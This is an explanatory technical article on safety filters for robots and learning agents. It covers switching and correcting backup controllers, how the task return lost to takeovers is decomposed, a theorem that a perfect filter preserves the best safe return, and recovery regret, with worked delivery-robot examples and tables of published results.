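# Task performance lost to conservative backup controllers and frequent takeovers

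## Splitting control between a task policy and a backup

Many robots, vehicles and learned agents run under two controllers. A task policy pursues the goal, such as driving a route, flying a mission or collecting the reward it was trained to maximize. A backup policy has the simpler job of keeping the machine safe, for example by braking to a stop. Software decides many times a second which policy's command reaches the motors. Engineers call the whole mechanism a safety filter. They use it because they can verify a simple backup but usually can't verify a complex task policy, which is often a neural network. However, each intervention replaces an action chosen for the task, so the machine may run slower, collect less reward or never finish.

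The idea is older than deep learning. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described software for installing new controllers on a running system, and demonstrated it on a process used in making semiconductors. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller designed specifically for it and a secondary controller derived from the well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The task policy may also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts how an F-16 student pilot blacked out in a hard turn in May 2016, and how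 an automatic system rolled the diving aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Depending on the field, the task policy is also called the nominal, primary or advanced controller, and the backup is called the fallback, recovery or baseline controller.

### One control cycle

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along pavements at a full speed of 2 metres per second, updates its command ten times a second, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its backup policy is to brake at full strength and then stand still. There is a bollard straight ahead.

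On each cycle the task policy reads the state and proposes an action, in this case to hold speed. The monitor, the part of the filter that checks actions, predicts where the robot would be one cycle later and simulates full braking from there. At 2.5 metres from the bollard, one more cycle at full speed would leave 2.3 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the filter passes the action unchanged. Two cycles later the robot is 2.1 metres away, and holding speed would leave only 1.9, which is too short to stop in. The filter discards the proposed action and brakes, and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the bollard. The check on the previous cycle had already established that the robot could stop from 2.1 metres. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe this as a recursive guarantee, meaning that if the backup works from the starting state and the model of the robot is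 accurate, the backup still works from every state that follows.

A switching filter executes either the task policy's action or the backup's, and a takeover is one or more consecutive steps under the backup. The Simplex architecture works this way. Under the current definition in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), the switching logic hands control to the verified controller whenever the system is about to leave the states from which that controller can keep it safe.

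Other filters change the action as little as they can. On each cycle they solve a small optimisation problem:

choose the action *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_task‖², subject to *u* keeping the system safe.

If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it corrects the action instead of handing full control to the backup. For the robot at 2.1 metres, braking at about half strength for one cycle is enough to keep a full stop possible. But this uses up the spare distance, so the robot needs almost full braking on the next cycle. Many correcting filters avoid this late, hard braking by using a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin, and a rule that the margin may shrink only slowly when little of it is left. The robot then starts to slow earlier and more gently. A correcting filter can also simulate a backup to work out which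 actions are safe, without ever executing the backup.

Near the edge of the safe region, control can alternate rapidly between the task policy and the backup, which engineers call chattering. For example, when a robot follows a pedestrian closely, the filter brakes and opens the gap, the task policy closes it, and the filter brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers among the effects. One remedy is to latch the takeover, so that the backup keeps control until some release condition holds, such as a complete stop. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the safety check passes. The choice affects task performance as well as comfort. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that very short backup intervals can cause chattering, while long ones can leave the task policy hardly ever in control.

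### Three nested sets

How often a filter intervenes depends on which states it treats as safe, and "safe" has at least three meanings here, each stricter than the last.

The loosest definition of a safe state covers every state that breaks no rule at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it counts as safe under this definition, even though no driver or program can prevent the crash.

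Removing all such doomed states leaves the maximal safe set, or viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one controller could keep the system safe forever. A robot that has the brakes described above and can only move in a straight line towards an obstacle is in this set exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*d*, where *d* is its distance from the obstacle in metres and *v* is its speed in metres per second.

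The recoverable set, which contains the states from which a given backup policy keeps the system safe, is usually smaller still. On the straight line, no policy can do better than full braking, so the two sets coincide. If the robot can also steer, then at 1.5 metres from the bollard and 2 metres per second it cannot stop in time, but it could swerve around. That state is in the maximal safe set but outside the recoverable set of a backup that only brakes. A filter built on that backup will never let the robot reach that state, although a backup that could swerve would keep the robot safe from there.

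In practice, a filter can simulate the backup only for a limited time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup can run for a horizon of *T* seconds without breaking a rule and end in a region already known to be safe, such as standing still clear of traffic. A longer horizon enlarges the set. The delivery robot needs two seconds to stop from full speed, so a one-second horizon would hold it to about 1 metre per second even on an empty pavement.

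Proof methods can shrink the set further. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that approximation errors accumulate during verification, so the region proved safe is often smaller than the region that is actually safe, and the system switches to its backup unnecessarily. Forbidding safe states or actions is called conservatism.

The least-restrictive filter, at the other extreme, intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter exists in principle, but it can't be computed for most robots because the standard numerical method only works for up to about six continuous state variables. Practical filters use a smaller safe set, which makes the quality of the backup important. A backup that is poor at reaching safety has to take over earlier and more often, since the filter must act while the backup can still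 succeed.

### Dividing up the lost return

Return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, usually discounted so that later reward counts for less. To say that a backup "costs" return, one needs something to compare with, and there are several candidates. Let every quantity below be an average over the same tasks, scored with the same reward:

- J_free is the best return any policy could reach with no safety constraint.
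- J_safe is the best return of any policy that never breaks the constraint.
- J_filter is the best return any task policy could reach through the given filter.
- J is the return observed.

Then

J_free − J = (J_free − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_filter) + (J_filter − J).

This equation holds for any numbers because its middle terms cancel, so it is bookkeeping and not a published theorem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines close counterparts to two of its terms, the best value among safe policies and the best value through a least-restrictive filter.

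The first difference is the performance lost to the safety constraint. A delivery robot that is allowed to bump a few people's ankles delivers faster than one that is not, and improving the backup can't recover that time. The second is the performance lost to the filter. It covers what a safe policy could have earned through actions the filter rules out, such as swerving past the bollard at speed. It may also include recovery regret, which is the expected value lost relative to the best available action in states where the backup is in control. The last difference is how much worse the task policy performs than the best policy for that filter.

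Suppose, again with invented figures, that return is the number of parcels delivered in a shift. A robot that ignores safety could deliver 50, the best safe robot 46, and the best robot with a brake-only filter 40. The deployed robot delivers 35. Of the 15 parcels lost, 4 are due to the safety constraint, 6 to the filter and 5 to the task policy. A backup that can swerve might recover some of the 6, and more training might recover some of the 5.

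In this scheme, return lost to chattering counts toward the task policy's shortfall if another task policy could operate behind the same filter without chattering. The loss is easy to blame on the filter because chattering happens at the filter's boundary. A policy trained without the filter and then placed behind it is especially prone to chattering, because nothing in its training discouraged it from pushing against that boundary.

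The second difference can also turn negative if the filter lets some unsafe shortcuts through, because J_filter may then exceed J_safe. This is a practical worry with learned filters. In tests by Oh and colleagues, a filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, while one that simulated the backup on every step allowed none.

Experiments rarely have access to J_free, so researchers compare the filtered policy with one trained without a filter, which also falls short of J_free. If the unfiltered policy falls short by more than the filtered one, adding the filter appears to raise return. Something like this happened when Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. The car trained behind the simulation-based filter ended with a clearly higher return than one trained without a filter by the same learning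 algorithm. On a second task, driving to a goal among pillars, the two were about equal. The unfiltered car also had an incentive to learn caution, because breaking the safety rule ended its episode and lost it all later reward. The result is good evidence that the filter did not impair learning and may have helped, but it is little evidence about J_free or how much return the constraint itself takes away.

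### What studies measure

Return is the most direct measure of lost task performance, but it depends on how the designer wrote the reward and can't be compared across tasks. Many studies instead report success rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal. This measure counts a robot that arrives forty minutes late as a success, so completion time is also useful when studies report it.

Other measures describe the filter's activity. The nominal share is the fraction of time steps on which the system executes the task policy's own action. The number of takeovers counts separate interventions, and it can differ sharply between filters with the same nominal share. For example, a latched filter may take over once for five seconds, while an unlatched one takes over twenty times for a quarter of a second each. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how long the backup is in control, how much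 it changes the command, and the volume of the safe set.

Wabersich and colleagues measure correction by adding up the distance between the proposed and executed commands over the whole run. They tried several filters on a simulated inverted pendulum whose task controller pushed hard towards the limits for six seconds. The filters with the largest safe sets changed the commands least, but all the filters tested made far larger total corrections than an ideal filter that was given every future command. The ideal filter overrode the controller for roughly the first two seconds and then stopped intervening. Minimizing the correction at each step therefore does not minimize the total.

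None of these activity measures is a substitute for measuring return. If the robot is waiting at a red light and its task policy keeps proposing to creep forward, the filter may override every command for a minute without reducing return, because the robot had to wait anyway. An override may also have little effect on return if it changes the command only slightly or replaces an action that was bad for the task as well as unsafe. Conversely, an overly cautious task policy that never approaches the boundary has a perfect nominal share but may earn very little return.

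Kim and colleagues compared three filters on two simulated tasks, averaging over five trials. One was model predictive shielding, the delivery robot's simulate-then-brake check. Another was Backup CBF, a correcting filter that uses a simulated backup to decide which actions are safe. On a highway, the nominal share was 67.5% with shielding and 60.8% with Backup CBF, and both cars completed the overtaking task. In a narrow hallway with a fast obstacle sweeping through it, the shares were 55.3% and 28.8%, and neither robot reached the goal.

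The 60.8% and 55.3% figures are close, yet one accompanied success and the other failure, probably because the two backups affected progress differently. The highway backup changed lanes unnecessarily but kept the car moving forward, whereas the hallway backup sent the robot back to a side pocket each time the obstacle approached, undoing its progress. However, the success score records only whether the goal was reached, and Kim and colleagues give no completion times, so the needless lane changes may still have slowed the highway cars.

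## The case that a backup need not lower achievable return

Oh and colleagues argue that a safety filter need not reduce performance, though engineers often assume it must. They prove that if the filter is permissive enough and the task policy trains with it switched on, the best policy behind the filter achieves the same return as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The return lost to the filter, J_safe − J_filter, is therefore zero.

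### The theorem and its proof

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy chooses an action *a* in the current state *s* and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the system moves to a next state whose probability depends only on *s* and *a*. Oh and colleagues add a failure set of states that the system must never enter, and call the result a safety-critical Markov decision process. The aim is to maximise expected discounted return while keeping the probability of ever entering the failure set at zero. Much other work on safe reinforcement learning only caps the expected amount of violation, so a policy can stay under the cap and still enter the failure set occasionally.

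Call an action safe in state *s* if every next state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set. A policy that starts in that set avoids failure for certain only if it always chooses safe actions. A perfect filter, which is the least-restrictive filter under another name, meets two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set:

- It outputs a safe action, whatever the task policy proposes.
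- If the proposed action is already safe, it outputs that action unchanged.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the filter may brake fully or make a small correction. A latched takeover does not meet the definition because it can override proposed actions that are safe.

The filtered process is the same system with the perfect filter treated as part of the environment. The task policy may propose any action, and the action the filter executes determines the next state and the reward. The policy is not penalized for being overridden and needs no information about the filter.

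The theorem applies to any task policy whose return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there, from every state in the maximal safe set. When run through the same filter on the original system, such a policy never fails, and its return is within ε of the best safe policy's. Training is also free of failures, whichever learning algorithm is used. An algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

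The proof has two steps:

1. Any policy run through the filter executes only safe actions, so it is a safe policy. Therefore J_filter ≤ J_safe.
2. Any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged and keeps its return. Therefore J_filter ≥ J_safe.

The two best values must then be equal. The ε carries over because a policy's return in the filtered process is the return from the actions it actually executes. Oh and colleagues argue state by state. In each state, the best value over all proposals, after filtering, equals the best value over safe actions, so both processes satisfy the same Bellman equation. This equation defines a state's value through the values of the states that follow, and it has only one bounded solution.

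In the delivery robot example, if the 10 centimetres that full braking leaves in front of the bollard matter for the task, a policy trained behind the filter can learn to propose half-strength braking at 2.1 metres instead, which is safe and passes the filter unchanged. The best policy never needs to trigger the backup, so a backup that performs the task badly doesn't lower the achievable return.

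An earlier result seems to contradict this. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, considered a policy that picks the action with the highest learned value and a filter that replaces it with the closest safe action. The closest safe action is not always the best one. If a robot proposes to pass just left of the bollard at full speed, the closest safe command might be to slow down, even though a wide swerve to the right would have let it keep its speed. Gros and colleagues concluded that filtering a policy that learned without regard to the filter is not optimal in general.

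Both results are correct because they concern different ways of training. In the filtered process, the robot slows down whenever it proposes "pass on the left", so the value it learns for that proposal is the value of slowing down. It therefore learns to propose the swerve. Gros and colleagues also offered remedies, such as choosing the safe action with the highest learned value.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the system nor the filter changes over time, and that a perfect filter exists. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as in a model with Gaussian noise, there may be no action that is safe with certainty, and the theorem then does not apply. Its benchmark is the best safe policy, so it does not address J_free − J_safe, the return lost to the safety rule itself.

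### When the filter protects a smaller set

Practical filters usually protect a set *C* that is smaller than the maximal safe set. Suppose the filter passes every action that is sure to keep the system in *C* and replaces every other action with one that does. The same two steps still work. Every policy run through the filter stays in *C*, and every policy that stays in *C* passes through unchanged. Therefore

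J_filter = J_C ≤ J_safe,

where J_C is the best return of any policy that never leaves *C*. With enough training the task policy becomes optimal within *C*, but the remaining loss, J_safe − J_C, stays however long it trains. The loss vanishes only if staying in *C* rules out nothing that the best safe policies need. A brake-only filter costs the delivery robot nothing on an empty pavement, but it costs time at every obstacle that the robot could have swerved around at speed.

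In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove that, with a correcting filter that simulates a backup, their trained policy is optimal among the policies the backup can certify. It therefore matches the best safe policy if the backup can certify a best safe policy. To measure the benefit of a better backup, they compare a hand-designed one with one they trained to reach a safe region quickly.

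In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. Replacing the hand-designed backup with a trained one enlarged the recoverable set by about 40% and reduced the typical sideways error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. Neither version left the lane in 10,000 episodes. The lane limit makes some of the remaining error unavoidable. Over whole cycles of the curve, a vehicle that tracked it perfectly inside the lane and held the lane's edge elsewhere would still have an error of about 0.35 metres. The hand-designed backup therefore accounted for a large part of the original error. Speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 metres per second, but the reward gave speed less weight.

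The second task was a vertical loop flown by a simulated quadrotor under a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. The trained backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and the position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. In both comparisons the task policy was trained with its filter active, so most of the difference probably comes from the backup.

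### Reaching the optimum, and keeping the filter on

The theorem is asymptotic, so it describes where training can end up but puts no limit on how long that takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) show how a filter that substitutes the closest safe action can slow learning. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, which they call action aliasing. For example, at 2.1 metres from the bollard, a correcting filter replaces accelerating, holding speed and quarter-strength braking with half-strength braking. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust them. If the best action were to brake harder than half strength, a policy that proposes to hold speed might never learn to do so.

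How much this matters depends on where the filter sits in the learning algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In their tests with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy. None failed to converge when it was part of the environment, the arrangement Oh and colleagues recommend.

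A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of each correction from the reward. With a second algorithm, A2C, the penalty greatly improved results on a pendulum and a quadrotor, but slightly lowered return on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. A penalty also changes the policy's objective, so the theorem no longer guarantees the best return on the original reward.

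The filter must also stay on after training. A policy trained with a filter may still propose unsafe actions, because the filter always made them harmless during training. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor, no episode was safe. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the policy had trained with it. The equality between J_filter and J_safe therefore applies to the policy and filter together.

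### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues took their two driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated problems for safe reinforcement learning. In Goal, the vehicle drives among pillars, and in Circle, it laps quickly inside a wall.

They first trained a neural fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is, then used them to build two filters. The value-based filter compares the network's estimate with a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car nearly stops without a violation. They trained the task policies behind these filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm. They compared the results with SAC without a filter and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations instead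 of overriding actions. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Only the value-based filter let any violations through, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The policy it filtered earned about as much as unfiltered SAC on both tasks, so only the rollout filter led to the higher return on Circle. CPO was far behind on Goal within the training budget and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, it still earned less than the rollout-filtered policy after converging.

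These results fit the theorem but test it only loosely. Nobody has calculated J_safe for either task, so the experiment can't show that the filtered policies reached it. The theorem does not predict the improvement over unfiltered SAC on Circle, which probably reflects faster learning. Neither filter was perfect, since even the rollout-based one relied on a learned fallback and a limited horizon and may have blocked some safe actions.

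The tasks were also easy to do safely. The circle lies inside the wall, the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars, and the car can always make itself safe by stopping, which an aircraft cannot do. The filter's fallback also took two million steps to train, more than ten times as many as each task policy, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's training.

### Learned filters on harder systems

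A stricter test needs a task whose best safe return is known, and *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes one. A mass moves along a line under limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the centre, but the reward favours points two units from the centre. The best safe controller can be worked out exactly and has a return of −219.37 (closer to zero is better).

| Filter used in training | Return | Safe episodes |
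|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Simplified model, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified model, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The safety figures cover starts from which safety was possible. With the exact filter, the trained policy came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The learned filter reduced the return by about 0.6%. The simplified filter, which ignored the limit on acceleration, reduced it by about 10% at its cautious setting, the kind of lasting loss expected from a filter that blocks too much. At its loose setting, the return exceeded J_safe, but only because every episode broke the rule.

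FAITH trains a safety critic that estimates the worst harm to follow from an action, assuming the system then does its best to limit it. A second network, the filter, learns to choose the executed action *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*_task‖² + λ · max(0, *Q*(*s*, *u*) + δ),

where *Q* is the predicted harm, with positive values meaning a violation, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. The task policy trains through this filter on the task reward alone. If no action looks safe, the same formula favours the least harmful one, whereas the definition of a perfect filter does not cover such states. Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version of their filter, and state that it does not guarantee anything for the learned one.

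FAITH was also tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, trained to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering protected areas, such as the space around a person. FAITH kept 99.95% of trials safe, compared with 80% for the unfiltered policy, and retained 97% of that policy's return. A simpler barrier filter that corrected only the commanded walking velocity kept 99.71% of trials safe when tuned for speed, with almost the same return as FAITH. At FAITH's level of safety, the simpler filter retained about 90% of the unfiltered policy's return.

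The results were less favourable when each trial began with a hard push to the robot. FAITH raised the share of safe trials from 22% to 85%, but return fell from 123 to 80 because the robot often gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. The strictest version of the simpler filter kept 84.5% of trials safe with a return of about 116, so the safety requirement alone probably explains only a small part of FAITH's loss of return.

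*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between theory and practice on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A learned adversary disturbed the robot as it tried to walk forward. A switching filter designed to be least-restrictive kept it safe in only 38% of 50 trials and often prevented real progress. A correcting filter, also built from learned safety values, kept it safe in every trial and changed the commands much less. The switching filter is in theory the more permissive of the two, but it doesn't act until the robot reaches the estimated edge of the safe set, which probably makes errors in the estimate more harmful. The robot's task controller had not trained behind either filter, so the experiment doesn't test the full method. But it shows that a filter can be least-restrictive by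 design and still obstruct the task when its safety estimates are learned.

### Filters in competitive games

An opponent can increase the return a robot loses to its filter by steering the robot into situations where the filter restricts its actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It measures a policy's exploitability, which is how far the policy's payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best possible response. The paper proves that if both players have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium of the filtered game, where neither can gain by changing policy, the executed policies are also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. As before, any safe change of policy that raised a player's payoff in the original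 game would pass through the filter and raise it in the filtered game too. The guarantee does not cover opponents who are willing to break the safety rules.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, and then trained the task policies with the filter in place. They compared these policies with four trained by other safe-learning methods, both before and after adding the filter to those four.

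The policy trained with the filter in place won 76.5% of its games, against 56% for the next best policy. Its strongest opponent in the pool won 11 percentage points more of their games than it did, compared with margins of 54 to 75 points for the other policies' strongest opponents. These margins probably understate how exploitable the policies are, because the pool contained only nine methods and no opponent trained specifically to beat each one. Even with the filter, the policy avoided violations in only 90% of games.

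On a physical robot facing a human, the policy reached the target line in seven of ten attacks, compared with five for the best alternative. That is too few trials to tell whether the policy is better.

Adding the filter to the other policies after training made them safer in the symmetric game, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, the filter cut the win rate of the strongest of these policies from 68% to 46% and hardly changed its rate of violations.

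## Backups that ignore the task and the reward they lose

Oh and colleagues' theorem describes the best task policy, which never needs to trigger the backup. Real task policies are worse than that, so takeovers happen. Some researchers attribute much of the lost return to the backup's actions during takeovers. In their view, backups brake, hover or retreat in states where another safe action would also have made progress on the task.

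### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced the filter that most of this work builds on. The filter generalizes the delivery robot's simulate-then-brake check. The designer supplies an accurate model of the system, a backup policy, and an invariant set, a group of states in which the backup provably keeps the system safe forever. On each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to *N* steps of the backup. If the simulated run reaches the invariant set without entering an unsafe state, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup's action.

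The filter is unlatched, and its computation per step grows only linearly with *N*. If time runs out, it can safely run the backup. Bastani proves the recursive guarantee by induction. Each new state is either one the filter has just checked or the next state on the backup's safe path.

Neither this check nor the backup uses the task reward. The backup combines a recovery policy that drives the robot to a safe resting state with a simple controller that holds it there. Bastani allows the recovery policy to be a trained neural network, but rewards it only for reaching the invariant set.

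Bastani tested the filter on the cart-pole, in which a cart must balance a pole, here while travelling to the right. Over runs of 200 steps, the task policy kept the pole within its limits even without the filter, so the interventions shortened the distance travelled and prevented no failures. Over 1,000 steps, however, the unfiltered policy's measured safety fell to almost zero, while the filtered policy's stayed at 100%. Bastani also tried a backup with no recovery policy. The cart then could not leave the invariant set, and it covered the least distance of all. The recovery policy also ignores the task, but it enlarges the recoverable set, which helped here as it did in Yun and colleagues' tests.

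### Recovery regret

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has an obstacle between it and its goal. The task policy proposes a path that would hit the obstacle, so the filter hands control to the backup, which brakes as hard as it can until the robot stops. The robot is safe, but it could have steered around the obstacle and kept going. If the task policy still proposes to drive straight ahead, the robot can only creep forward until there is no room left, and may never reach the goal. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise treats a safe stop as only one possible aim of recovery.

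Banerjee and colleagues measure the loss as recovery regret:

RR = E_{s∼ρ} [ 1_b(*s*) · ( V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, π_b(*s*)) ) ]

Here π_b is the backup policy, and 1_b(*s*) equals 1 if the backup is in control in state *s* and 0 otherwise. V\*(*s*) is the best return obtainable from *s*, and Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the return from taking action *a* once and then acting as well as possible. Their difference is the return lost when the backup acts for one step, including later effects such as the time a robot needs to regain speed after braking. The distribution ρ describes how often the filtered system visits each state, with later visits discounted and the weights summing to one. V\* and Q\* refer to the best safe policy, so the calculation excludes any return lost to the safety rule itself.

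Recovery regret is an average per step. A standard result, the performance-difference lemma, converts it into lost return. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002) and states it for any two policies. When one of them is the best safe policy, the derivation is short. Let *g*_t be the value lost at step *t*:

*g*_t = V\*(*s*_t) − Q\*(*s*_t, *a*_t) = V\*(*s*_t) − *r*_t − γV\*(*s*_{t+1}), on average,

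where γ is the discount factor. Multiply each *g*_t by γ^t and add them up. Every V\* term except the first cancels with part of the term before it, leaving V\*(*s*_0) minus the discounted reward actually collected. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the general lemma with the same cancellation. The total shortfall is therefore the discounted sum of the losses at each step. Since either the backup or the task policy is in control on every step, the sum splits in two:

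J_safe − J = (RR + TR) / (1 − γ),

where TR is the task policy's own regret, the same average taken over the states in which its action goes through.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the best safe policy earns one unit of reward per step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The backup controls 10% of the visited steps, weighted by discount, and each of those steps loses 0.5. Recovery regret is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the lost return is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the task policy also loses 0.02 on each of the other 90% of steps, that adds 1.8 to the loss, and the total return is 93.2.

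The return lost to takeovers depends on how much reward the backup loses at each step, as well as on how often it takes over. With γ at 0.99, a backup that is in control on only 1% of steps, spread evenly over a long episode, would reduce discounted return by about 5 if it lost 5 in reward on each of those steps. Timing matters too, because the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. A takeover late in a long episode therefore barely affects discounted return, even if it stops the robot from finishing the task.

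Recovery regret shows where the loss occurs, but not which change would remove it. With a perfect filter, better training could reduce recovery regret to zero without changing the backup. An overly cautious task policy may also have zero recovery regret, because the return lost to its caution is counted against the policy itself.

### Planning the recovery

Banerjee and colleagues' remedy, dynamic model predictive shielding, keeps the safety check and changes what happens when a proposal fails it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions *a*_0, …, *a*_n that maximises

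*r*(*s*_0, *a*_0) + γ*r*(*s*_1, *a*_1) + … + γ^(n−1) *r*(*s*_{n−1}, *a*_{n−1}) + γ^n Q(*s*_n, *a*_n),

subject to every state along the way being recoverable by the ordinary backup. The filter executes the first action of the plan and then starts again with the task policy's next proposal. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup takes over. The safety guarantee therefore still depends on the simple backup and the accuracy of the model, and nobody has to verify the planner's choices in advance.

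The last term, Q, is the task policy's learned estimate of future return, which makes up for the planner's short horizon. In one illustration, the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle that lowers the reward lies beyond the planning horizon on the right. Because the learned estimate accounts for the puddle, the planner goes left.

At 2.1 metres from the bollard, the delivery robot's planner might combine half-strength braking with a turn, as long as full braking from any point along the way would still keep the robot clear of the bollard. The full-speed swerve from 1.5 metres would still be forbidden, because planning helps the robot choose better among recoverable actions but doesn't make more actions recoverable.

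Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks at least in proportion to γ^n as the planning depth *n* grows, if the planner has unlimited time to search. The proof bounds the loss on a single planned step:

V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*_0) ≤ 2*B*γ^n + ε,

where *B* is the largest error in the learned estimate Q at the end of the plan, and ε is the shortfall from an incomplete search. The intuition is that a wrong estimate does less damage when it applies further in the future.

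The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, γ^n is still 0.95 at the depth of 5 used in the experiments, and it falls to 0.5 only at a depth of about 69. At practical depths, the accuracy of the learned estimate therefore matters far more to the guarantee than depth does. The proof also assumes that the planner can choose the best sequence of actions. If that sequence leaves the recoverable set, the planner has to reject it, and the bound doesn't cover the resulting loss.

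When there are only a few discrete actions, a simpler way to choose a replacement is to pick the permitted action with the highest learned value, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This needs no search but relies heavily on the learned values. On one of the hardest tasks Banerjee and colleagues tested, their planner did much worse at a depth of one step than at a depth of five. At a depth of nine, it learned faster than at five but reached the same final performance, so short plans were enough there despite the weak bound.

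### Results on thirteen tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared ordinary and dynamic shielding on five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, one or two circular walls surround the goal, and each wall has a rotating opening. Thicker walls leave the robot less time to get through. The researchers ran each moving-obstacle task with a robot that can accelerate in any direction and with one that has two separately driven wheels. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured at the end of training. Interventions are counted per episode.

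| Task | Return, ordinary | Return, dynamic | Interventions, ordinary | Interventions, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 8.6 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obstacle on the route | −1.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 85.1 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Road, one dimension | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving obstacles, any direction | −1.3 | 13.2 | 144.1 | 9.3 |
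| Moving obstacles, wheeled | 6.3 | 7.4 | 144.9 | 105.2 |
| One gate, any direction | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One gate, wheeled | 11.4 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Two gates, any direction | 11.5 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.5 |
| Two gates, wheeled | 10.9 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 5.5 |
| Two thick gates, any direction | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| Two thick gates, wheeled | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |

The paper's main claim is that dynamic shielding intervened 76% less often and achieved 29% higher returns. The first figure matches the table's averages for the moving tasks, 21.3 interventions versus 90.4. The second appears to use the wrong baseline. Summed over all tasks, ordinary shielding's return was 29% lower than dynamic shielding's, which makes dynamic shielding's return about 41% higher. Neither return percentage means much, because the sum combines rewards on different scales and four tasks produce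 over 90% of the difference.

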